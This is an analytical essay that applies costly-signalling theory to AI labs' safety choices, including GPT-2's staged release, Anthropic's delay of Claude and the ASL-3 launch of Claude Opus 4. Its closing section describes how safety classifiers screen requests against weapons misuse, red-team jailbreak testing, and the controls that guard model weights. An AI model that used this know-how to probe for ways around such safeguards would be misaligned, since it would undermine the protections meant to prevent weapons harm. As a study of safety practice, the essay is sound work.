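# Costly signals of sincerity in AI labs' safety decisions

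## How a costly action can reveal a motive

A costly signal is an action that reveals a hidden trait because those without the trait would find the action too costly. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain hiring, and political scientists later used it to study how governments make threats and promises believable. It also applies to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these labs, most prominently Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, say that they put safety ahead of revenue, speed and alliances. As evidence, they point to sacrifices such as delaying releases, turning away customers and refusing military uses. Sceptics answer that such decisions make good advertising, or that the lab had little to lose. They disagree about whether the labs are sincere, meaning that they act for the safety reasons they give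 and not because the decisions benefit them.

A lab's statements cannot settle whether it is sincere. A reputation for care can help a lab with customers, recruits and regulators, so a lab that wanted only profit would have reason to publish the same principles as a sincere one. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that explicit ethical commitments "do not and cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent". To serve as signals, they would first have to reliably accompany ethical conduct.

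Online labor markets show how a free claim can lose its value. *Can costly signals fix hiring*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes platforms that let freelancers state for free how many hours a week they were available. At first, those who claimed high availability received more invitations and signed more contracts. Eventually, 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more regardless of how busy they were, and those who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations barely more often than the rest.

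### Spence's education model

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) examines what can inform an employer when free claims cannot. In its model, the employer can see an applicant's education but learns how productive the applicant is only some time after hiring. Applicants come in two groups, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a low-productivity applicant *y*, in money and effort, and a high-productivity applicant only *y*/2.

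Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Only reaching the threshold raises pay, so each applicant chooses either no education or exactly *y\**. A low-productivity applicant, whose cost of studying is *y\**, chooses none if 1 > 2 − *y\**. A high-productivity applicant, whose cost is *y\**/2, chooses *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. If *y\** is 1.5, studying would leave the low-productivity applicant with 0.5 and the high-productivity applicant with 1.25, while either would get 1 without it. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, although in this example it makes nobody more productive.

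The sorting depends on the cost falling more heavily on people who lack the trait. Spence shows that if education cost both groups the same, employers in a stable market could learn nothing useful from it. Sorting can fail even when the costs differ. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone below the education threshold is unproductive and pays everyone else the average wage, which is 1.5 when the groups are of equal size. If the threshold is only 0.4, a low-productivity applicant who studies keeps 1.1, more than the wage of 1 for not studying. Everybody therefore studies, and the employer learns nothing from the requirement. Observers would likewise learn nothing from a safety practice that every lab adopts because the public expects it.

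Two parts of Spence's job-market model fit AI labs badly. Employers in the model eventually learn how productive each recruit is and correct their mistaken beliefs. Outsiders seldom learn a company's motives so clearly, so they can misjudge them for years. Job applicants in the model also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas a lab faces the same public repeatedly and has a reputation to protect.

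### Two labs, one decision

A sincere lab and a cynical one lose the same amount of money by turning away a customer, but they differ in how much they care about the result. Game theorists use the same structure for disputes between states. In *Costly Signaling*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, the less resolved party refuses to take the costly action because it cares less about the issue.

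Three quantities are enough for a simple model. The gross cost, *c*, is what the lab expects, when it decides, to lose in revenue, time or allies. The private benefit, *b*, is what it expects to gain for itself from the same action, such as customers, staff or weaker rivals. The safety value, *v*, is how much a sincere lab would pay for the safety effect itself. A profit-only lab puts no value on that effect and acts only if *b* > *c*. A sincere lab acts if *b* + *v* > *c*. The action therefore separates them only when

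*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*,

which is to say when the net cost, *c* − *b*, is above zero and below *v*. The figures below could be millions of dollars.

| *c* | *b* | *v* | Profit-only lab's gain from acting | Sincere lab's gain from acting | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 400 | −200 | +200 | Only the sincere lab |
| 300 | 350 | 400 | +50 | +450 | Both |
| 600 | 100 | 400 | −500 | −100 | Neither |

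The gross cost is 300 in each of the first two rows, so a lab could truthfully report the same sacrifice in both. The sacrifice reveals the motive only in the first row, because in the second a lab with no interest in safety would have made it too. Spence described the same effect in the job market, where education may stop working as a signal once it pays well enough for other reasons that everyone invests in it. Inferring a motive from a lab's decision therefore requires estimating *b* as carefully as *c*. *b* is usually harder to estimate, since a lab has good reason to publicize what it gave up and little reason to publicize what it gained.

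In the third row, a sincere lab also declines to act, because the sacrifice is greater than what safety is worth to it. A lab's failure to make an enormous sacrifice is therefore only weak evidence that it is insincere. Rosenstock raises this problem for AI companies, which can send cheap signals without changing their behavior much but may be unable to send expensive ones and stay competitive. There may be no action that a sincere lab would take and an insincere one would not. In one of Spence's variations, applicants can buy education only in amounts of one or three units. One unit is too little to distinguish the productive group and three is more than that group will buy, so education cannot serve as a signal.

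### How far to update

Real cases are never as clear as the table, because outsiders do not know *b*, *c* or *v* exactly and labs misjudge them too. A more realistic approach is to estimate how often each kind of lab would take a given action, then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a lab is sincere or profit-only. Suppose also that 80% of sincere labs would take the action in question and 20% of profit-only labs would. After seeing the action, the observer should put the probability of sincerity at

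(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If the private benefit is larger, so that 60% of profit-only labs would also act, the same calculation gives a 57% probability of sincerity (0.4 / 0.7), only slightly above the observer's initial 50%. Given that starting point, the result depends only on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 3 in the second. Refusing to act can then change the estimate more than acting does. If a lab declines in the second case, the probability of sincerity drops from 50% to 33%, because profit-only labs refuse twice as often as sincere ones.

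The observer's starting belief also matters. Someone who began at 20% and saw the 4-to-1 action would end at 50%, so reasonable people can disagree about a company after seeing the same decision. Repeated actions should bring them closer together. Two independent actions at 4 to 1 would take an observer who began at 50% to 94%. But a lab's decisions are often not independent. If a private benefit, such as a brand built on caution, explains the first sacrifice, it may well explain the second too, so the second adds much less evidence.

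The private benefit also includes any goodwill a lab gains by appearing sincere, and the larger that reward, the weaker the action is as evidence of sincerity. Suppose again that *c* = 300 and *v* = 400, and that the action brings a lab 100 in ordinary advantages plus goodwill that rises in proportion to outsiders' belief in its sincerity, up to 250 if they are certain. Neither complete trust nor complete distrust would be correct, because complete trust would raise *b* to 350 and lead profit-only labs to act too, while complete distrust would leave *b* at 100 and only sincere labs would act. A profit-only lab is indifferent when 100 + 250*p* = 300, where *p* is the probability outsiders assign to a lab that acts being sincere, so *p* = 80%. If sincere and profit-only labs are equally common, that belief is correct when all the sincere labs and a quarter of the profit-only labs act. If complete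 trust were worth 400 instead of 250, *p* would fall to 50%, every profit-only lab would act, and the action would reveal nothing about a lab's motive.

### The cost that counts

Each of these calculations uses the cost a lab expected when it decided. The actual cost can be very different, and it is the wrong number to use. A lab might turn down a contract expecting to lose 50 and gain 100 in goodwill. If the customer retaliates and the loss grows to 300, the decision looks like a sacrifice, but a lab that cared only about profit would have made the same choice on the same forecast. Another lab might expect to lose 300 and gain 100, then come out ahead because the lost customers return within a month. Its decision is still good evidence of a motive other than profit, because it was willing to take the loss it expected.

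Uncertain losses count at their expected size. A one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000 is an expected cost of 200, whether or not the loss happens. An observer can therefore learn more from forecasts, internal documents and market conditions from the time of a decision than from later accounts of how much it hurt. Audiences may not reason this way, because, as Kai Quek points out, they are persuaded by the cost they perceive rather than the real one (Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*). A lab that suffers visibly may win more credit than it earned, and one that took a large risk and got lucky may win none.

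Outsiders learn nothing about a lab's motive from a cost it was forced to bear. If a law requires every lab to test its models before release, sincere and profit-only labs test at the same rate, so under Bayes' rule the testing gives an observer no reason to think a lab more or less sincere. Spence drew this distinction with two terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis. "Signals" are traits a person can change, such as education, and "indices" are traits a person cannot change, such as age. Many real cases mix the two. A government may impose a penalty that a lab did not choose, but if the lab could end the penalty by giving way and does not, it is choosing to bear the cost of each further month. Similarly, only the part of a safety measure that goes beyond the legal minimum can be evidence of why the lab adopted it.

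A costly action can reveal a motive even if it wasn't meant as a signal. The job applicants in Spence's model may study simply because it pays, and employers can still draw conclusions from their diplomas. A costly decision that a lab made quietly may be better evidence of its motive than a public one, since a lab that expected no audience would not have made it to win goodwill.

### Four ways to pay

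Political scientists classify costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and on what condition. Reiter (2025), in his *Introduction* to a study of American security commitments, traces one type to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states can make a commitment credible by making it impossible or very expensive to break. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished this "tying hands" from "sinking costs". A leader who ties hands suffers a cost, at home or abroad, only on failing to follow through, while a leader who sinks costs, for example by mobilizing troops, bears them at the outset. Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in timing and in whether the cost depends on later conduct. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

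Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One of its case studies, on private companies, compares the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 with that of Anthropic's Claude.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | An AI example from CSET |
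|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only on breaking its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | None | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At once | Keeping its word lets the sender recover some of the cost | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret |

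CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. That describes tying hands well but sunk costs poorly, since a sunk cost is gone whatever the sender does next, and the difference matters for inferring motives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often conflated. A pledge that would be ruinous to break binds a profit-only lab as firmly as a sincere lab, so it helps outsiders predict a lab's conduct whatever its motive. A months-long delay that loses revenue doesn't commit the lab to anything, but if no private benefit covers the loss, the delay is some evidence of why the lab waited. Reducible costs resemble pledges because a profit-only lab will also follow through to get its money back.

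To test how well each mechanism convinces people, Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, the average rating fell from 3.42 at no cost to 2.99 at low cost, then rose to 4.27 at high cost. Ratings followed a similar pattern for tied hands (4.45, 4.18, 4.91) and, more faintly, for installment costs (4.00, 3.85, 4.35), where the difference between no cost and high cost was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

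The low-cost ratings fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. A lab that advertises a trivial sacrifice might do no better than one that advertises none. But Quek's results come from invented countries and may not apply to companies. They also measure what convinces survey participants, not what should convince them. Reducible costs scored well, for example, though they are the costs that a cynical sender who expects to follow through can most easily bear.

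### Rivals, and companies with mixed motives

Rival labs, like the public, watch what a lab does. A lab that would gladly slow down if its competitors did may press on because it distrusts them. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) studies the equivalent problem between states. Its central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The signal must be risky enough to deter an exploiter from sending it, but safe enough that a well-meaning party still dares to. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Applied to AI, the model suggests that one lab's unilateral restraint could give its rivals useful information, even if the restraint slows nobody else down.

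Kydd's states and the labs in the table are each treated as having a single mind, but a company's founders, investors, safety researchers and sales staff may all back the same decision for different reasons. Rosenstock lists among the open problems whether the "sender" of a signal is the organization, the individual developer or something else. It makes more sense to treat sincerity as a matter of degree. Spence allowed for a continuum of types instead of two, and the lab model can do the same if *v* is any number from zero upward, representing what the company as a whole, after its internal arguments, will pay for safety. An action then gives a minimum for *v*. A lab that acts at *c* = 300 and *b* = 100 has revealed a *v* above 200. If *b* is 280, it has revealed only that *v* is above 20, and if *b* is 350, it has revealed nothing. None of these results shows whether the lab would give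 up 2,000.

Patell and Guest (2026) discuss that last gap in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. They describe two problems that also apply to companies. In a "power shift", the stakes grow so much that past behavior no longer predicts future behavior, and an insincere actor may accept modest losses now to be trusted when there is more to gain. In the model, that future gain is part of *b*, but an outside observer is likely to miss it. In a "type shift", the actor changes, because new people take over or the existing ones come to want different things. The floor under *v* describes the people who made the decision, at the time they made it, and a company can replace its board, its investors and much of its staff within a few years.

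## Delaying GPT-2 and the first Claude

### GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab with no product to sell, announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to write by predicting the next word across 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published a much smaller version and held back the full one, along with the training data and code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some outside researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field debated what to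 publish.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. By May it had settled on a staged release, publishing increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over several months. It also shared the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security before releasing them publicly. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revision of OpenAI's original stance.

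| Public release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

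The follow-up research found that GPT-2 could deceive people. In August OpenAI reported a study by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey by the same researchers, the three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone.

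OpenAI found little actual misuse of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some users discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers warned that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that the danger was never large. The second explanation is better supported, at least for the last stage, because the half-size model was almost as convincing as the full one and had been public since August without visible harm.

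A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that some researchers accused the company of withholding the model to generate media hype. He made a case for releasing it but did not claim to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

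OpenAI could hardly have lost revenue by waiting. It had no paying customers and gave the smaller versions away, so the full model would have been free too. Others saw commercial uses for GPT-2. By July, Deep TabNine, a tool developed by a former OpenAI intern, was using it to complete programmers' code, but OpenAI was not charging for such uses. OpenAI's first commercial language product, paid access to the successor model GPT-3, came in June 2020. The delay did take staff time, including long negotiations with research partners, and it irritated researchers who expected open publication. Synced (2019) called the withholding an "unusual step".

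OpenAI had so little to lose by delaying GPT-2 that a small private benefit would have been enough to persuade a purely self-interested lab to do it. The delay had several possible benefits. The announcement drew heavy press coverage, to which Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early online talk of misuse. OpenAI ended its February and November posts with an invitation to apply for jobs. It could also still show the model to investors. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that a group of its researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2. Gates had been the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in the company, and the demonstration won him over.

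None of this proves the delay was a stunt. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, published nearly a year before GPT-2, that safety concerns would reduce what it published, and nine months of research with outside partners was more than a publicity campaign needed. But these steps also required little sacrifice. The delay can show that OpenAI's staff took the question seriously, but not that they would have given up much to answer it.

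The delay also became less protective as it went on. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". Providing that test case may have been the delay's most lasting purpose. Irene Solaiman, the release report's first author, wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that experts still recommended staged release. She also described how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model itself leaked 12 days later.

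### Holding back Claude

Some of the people behind GPT-2 soon faced a similar decision with more money at stake. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Dario Amodei led the research team that built the model, and that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, made the public case for withholding it. Both men helped found Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. The company returned to the approach in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

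According to Hao, Amodei argued inside OpenAI after GPT-2 that the lab should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. This approach gives a lab time to study a powerful model before others have one, but it also gives the lab a lead over its rivals, which is valuable whether or not the lab cares about safety.

Accounts differ slightly on when Claude was ready. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first version's training to the spring of 2022, while Perrigo, in the *Time* profile *Inside Anthropic*, writes that training finished that summer. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, at least six months after it had a working model and fifteen weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

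Anthropic's explanation has changed in emphasis over the years. In March 2023, six days before the launch, it wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research first and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Perrigo writes that Amodei feared the consequences of releasing so powerful a system and kept testing it internally. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had been "worried that it would kick off an arms race", as NDTV reported. These reasons are compatible, and the concern about racing fits the 2023 statement well, since a lab that waits for public systems to catch up is trying not to push the frontier forward. However, all of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success.

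Anthropic seems to have made no public announcement when it decided to delay the first Claude, so the delay is better evidence of motive than OpenAI's well-publicized handling of GPT-2. But Anthropic also had reason to show caution to its own staff. Its founders had left OpenAI in a dispute with OpenAI's leadership and recruited people who wanted a more cautious lab, and a hurried launch might have driven some of them away.

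### What Anthropic expected to lose

On the same podcast, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He is probably right, since ChatGPT became the product most people associated with AI and Anthropic entered the market as one of several companies trying to catch up. But he said this in 2026, and only the cost he expected in the summer of 2022 bears on his motive.

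Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a release could bring "fame and fortune" to a startup of about 50 people. That suggests he expected to give up something substantial, though Perrigo was writing after the event. The best evidence that nobody expected a success on ChatGPT's scale comes from OpenAI, which launched it as a low-key "research preview". OpenAI's customers were already making wide use of the underlying model, GPT-3.5, and it had caused no comparable excitement. If OpenAI did not foresee the boom when it was about to launch the product, Anthropic could not have been confident of one months earlier.

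The expected loss from delaying Claude depends on how likely success seemed at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that being first was worth $5 billion if the chatbot became a sensation, and that Amodei put the chance of that at 5%. The expected loss from waiting would have been $250 million, though someone who knows how ChatGPT turned out might put the loss at the full $5 billion. Even $250 million would have been a serious sacrifice for Anthropic, which had announced $580 million in funding in April 2022. At a 1% chance, the expected loss would have been $50 million, which the benefits of waiting might have offset.

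The fifteen weeks between the launches of ChatGPT and Claude may be a further reason to discount the delay as a costly signal. By December 2022 a rival had released a chatbot and demand was obvious, so waiting could no longer prevent a race from starting, yet Anthropic did not launch until March. It may have had safety work to finish, or it may have needed that long to turn a research model into a product. If it needed the time for product work, a decision in late summer to launch at once would have put Claude on the market in about December, after ChatGPT. A decision in June could have put it there a couple of months before ChatGPT. Anthropic would then have given up a chance at a short lead. However, a company in a hurry can move faster, and according to press accounts, OpenAI prepared ChatGPT for release in about two weeks.

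By waiting, Anthropic also saved the expense of serving the public, avoided the embarrassment of an unreliable chatbot, and kept its cautious reputation with staff. It had enough cash to go without revenue for a while. A profit-only startup might well have waited for some of these reasons, although most would have been tempted to launch before the end of the year. If 80% of sincere labs and 50% of profit-only labs would have waited as long as Anthropic did, an observer who started at even odds that Anthropic was sincere should end at about 62%. Those rates are guesses, but it would be hard to justify a much stronger conclusion from what outsiders know about Anthropic's expectations in 2022.

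The company recovered quickly. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google committed another $2 billion. Amodei could not have counted on either investment when he decided to wait.

### Whether waiting slowed the race

If Anthropic waited to avoid an arms race, it delayed one by a few months at most. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. In November 2023, *The Atlantic* reported that the executives had heard Anthropic was working on one. By that account, Anthropic helped start the race by building Claude, even though it had not released the model.

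The reports do not show that the delay was pointless. The decision to launch ChatGPT was OpenAI's, and if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer, the scramble that followed ChatGPT might have begun months sooner. There are also degrees of restraint. A lab can decline to build a model, build it in secret, build it and let word get out, demonstrate it to create excitement, or sell it to the public, and each step probably speeds up competitors more than the one before. Anthropic did not take the last two steps. Its critics can reply that it could also have declined to build the model, and that a lab training models near the frontier should expect its rivals to find out.

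While preparing GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI asked professional forecasters what would reduce the risk of accelerating the industry. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and the company's tests, reports that their answers included delaying the launch by a further six months and publicizing it more quietly. The forecasters therefore thought that a delay of the length Anthropic chose could have some effect. A sincere lab could reasonably have expected some benefit from waiting in 2022, even if the benefit turned out to be small. Anthropic did not keep to this approach for long, and was releasing frontier models within a few years.

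### The CSET report and OpenAI's boardroom

The delay became a well-known example of a costly signal in October 2023, when Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used it as a case study in the CSET report. They wrote that by waiting "until another company put out a similarly capable product", Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which the sender pays over time and cannot recover. In their view, Anthropic aimed to promote better norms across the industry rather than make up the losses later with a larger market share.

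That last claim assumes what a costly signal is supposed to demonstrate. The three authors did not estimate what Anthropic expected to lose or what it gained by waiting, and without both numbers, the delay is not enough to rule out a commercial motive. Their claim that the delay carried a cost that a statement of principles does not is better supported.

For contrast, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner chose the GPT-4 system card. Researchers had found it useful for understanding the model's risks, but the three judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency at other companies, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. Even a lab that wanted only a good reputation could also easily publish a system card, since doing so takes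 staff time and may attract some bad press but requires little other sacrifice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept a finished model from the public through the autumn and winter of 2022–23. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, by its own account, spent about eight months on safety research and testing. It launched the model on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic launched Claude. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so it gave up much less by holding back GPT-4 than Anthropic did by holding back Claude.

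The comparison was awkward for Toner because she sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Futurism, summarizing a *New York Times* report, describes an email in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded her for the paper and said that she had put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased some passages better.

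The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarizes a *New Yorker* account in which Altman then spoke to directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and regarded the discussions as a normal board debate. The board dismissed him in November 2023. He returned four and a half days later after pressure from Microsoft and the staff, and Toner lost her seat. In an interview the following May, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024).

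The quarrel may be evidence that labs benefit privately from restraint. If Altman sincerely believed that a few pages in a think-tank report could damage OpenAI, then a reputation for caution was commercially valuable by 2023, and Anthropic gained something from having one. But Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought the paper was a pretext, since removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority with which to choose new directors. If Gwern was right, the dispute was about control of OpenAI, and Altman's anger is little evidence of what Anthropic's reputation was worth.

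## Launching Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, on 22 May 2025. This time it made sacrifices at the launch itself, using extra computing power to screen the model's conversations, blocking some harmless requests and making its own staff go through more steps to access the model. These safeguards came from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in 2023, which bases the protections a model must have on what it can do. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the policy's third tier, requires stronger protection against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under the second tier, ASL-2.

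### What Anthropic switched on

The deployment measures, one of ASL-3's two parts, are meant to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said they target extended help with a whole weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

The main deployment measure is a set of classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. In automated tests with attacks unlike those in the training data, the classifiers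 raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to about 95%. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a stricter prototype, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten of the dangerous questions they were given.

Anthropic initially limited Opus 4's classifiers to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes further layers. Slower monitoring systems look for harmful conversations after the fact, outsiders can earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic planned to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a weakness. Organizations it had vetted could apply for exemptions.

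Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run Claude without any safeguards. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit would slow a thief down and give Anthropic more time to notice.

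### Why Anthropic acted before it was sure

Under the RSP, a model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had reached this threshold. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It launched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, according to the models' system card.

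After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier in 2025, Anthropic had decided that its next top model would have the stronger protections whether or not tests showed it needed them. It said it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice running them. It also said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The RSP gave Anthropic little choice about activating ASL-3, though Anthropic presented it as a voluntary precaution. The policy requires the higher standard for any model that Anthropic has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Once the tests on Opus 4 came back ambiguous, Anthropic could activate ASL-3, postpone the launch while it tested further, or break or rewrite the policy. Anthropic says such testing takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. Activating ASL-3 was therefore probably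 the fastest way to release Opus 4 without breaking a public promise, and a lab that cared only about profit might well have done the same.

The decision is still some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic itself judged whether the tests were ambiguous, and a lab that cared only about profit would have been tempted to read the results more favorably. Anthropic could have declared Opus 4 safely below the threshold, and few outsiders had the data to contradict it, though some critics doubted that Anthropic could rule out the danger even for the weaker Sonnet 4.

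### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic had good estimates of the classifiers' downsides before it launched Opus 4, so this case depends less on hindsight than the delay of the first Claude does. Four months earlier, Sharma and colleagues had estimated that classifiers would add 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model and raise refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. Both figures come from tests in which classifiers built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. For Opus 4, Anthropic said only that it expected a "moderate" overhead.

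The method behind the 23.7% figure can also be used to estimate the overhead for Opus 4. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges with Claude, the average request contained 19,323 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average answer 607. Requests were long because they included the earlier conversation and any attached documents. The request classifier reads the whole request, and the answer classifier reads the whole answer. Sharma and colleagues priced this reading at the rates Anthropic charged its customers.

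Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list price was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so one million average requests cost about $67,100. The classifiers read 19.9 billion tokens over those requests, which costs $15,900 at Haiku's price of $0.80 per million. That is 23.8% of $67,100, which matches the published estimate apart from rounding.

Opus 4 launched at five times Sonnet's price, so a million requests of the same length cost about $335,400. Classifiers of the same size would still cost $15,900, or 4.8% of the new total, a smaller share than with Sonnet.

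| Assumed overhead | Where the figure comes from | Extra cost per million Opus 4 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | The 2025 estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applied unchanged | $79,500 |
| 4.8% | The 2025 classifiers at list prices | $15,900 |
| 1% | Anthropic's 2026 estimate for a cheaper system | $3,400 |

List prices include Anthropic's profit margin, so its costs were lower than the dollar amounts in the table. The percentages are less affected if the margins on the two models were similar.

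The 4.8% may be too low. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5% as much computing power as the paper's version of the earlier system. The successor screens every conversation with a test of the model's internal activity that takes very little computing power, and sends only about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor's overhead at roughly 1% on Opus 4's traffic. If both figures are right, the earlier system would have added nearly 30% to the computing power needed to run Opus 4. The 1% is rounded, so this calculation is imprecise, but an overhead well above 4.8% seems possible.

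Anthropic therefore expected a real but bearable cost, between a twentieth and a third of what it spent on running one of its models. Use of Sonnet 4 did not add to this cost. Because the cost would continue for as long as the classifiers stayed on, it was an installment cost in Quek's terms, though Anthropic had reserved the right to stop paying it.

### Refused biologists

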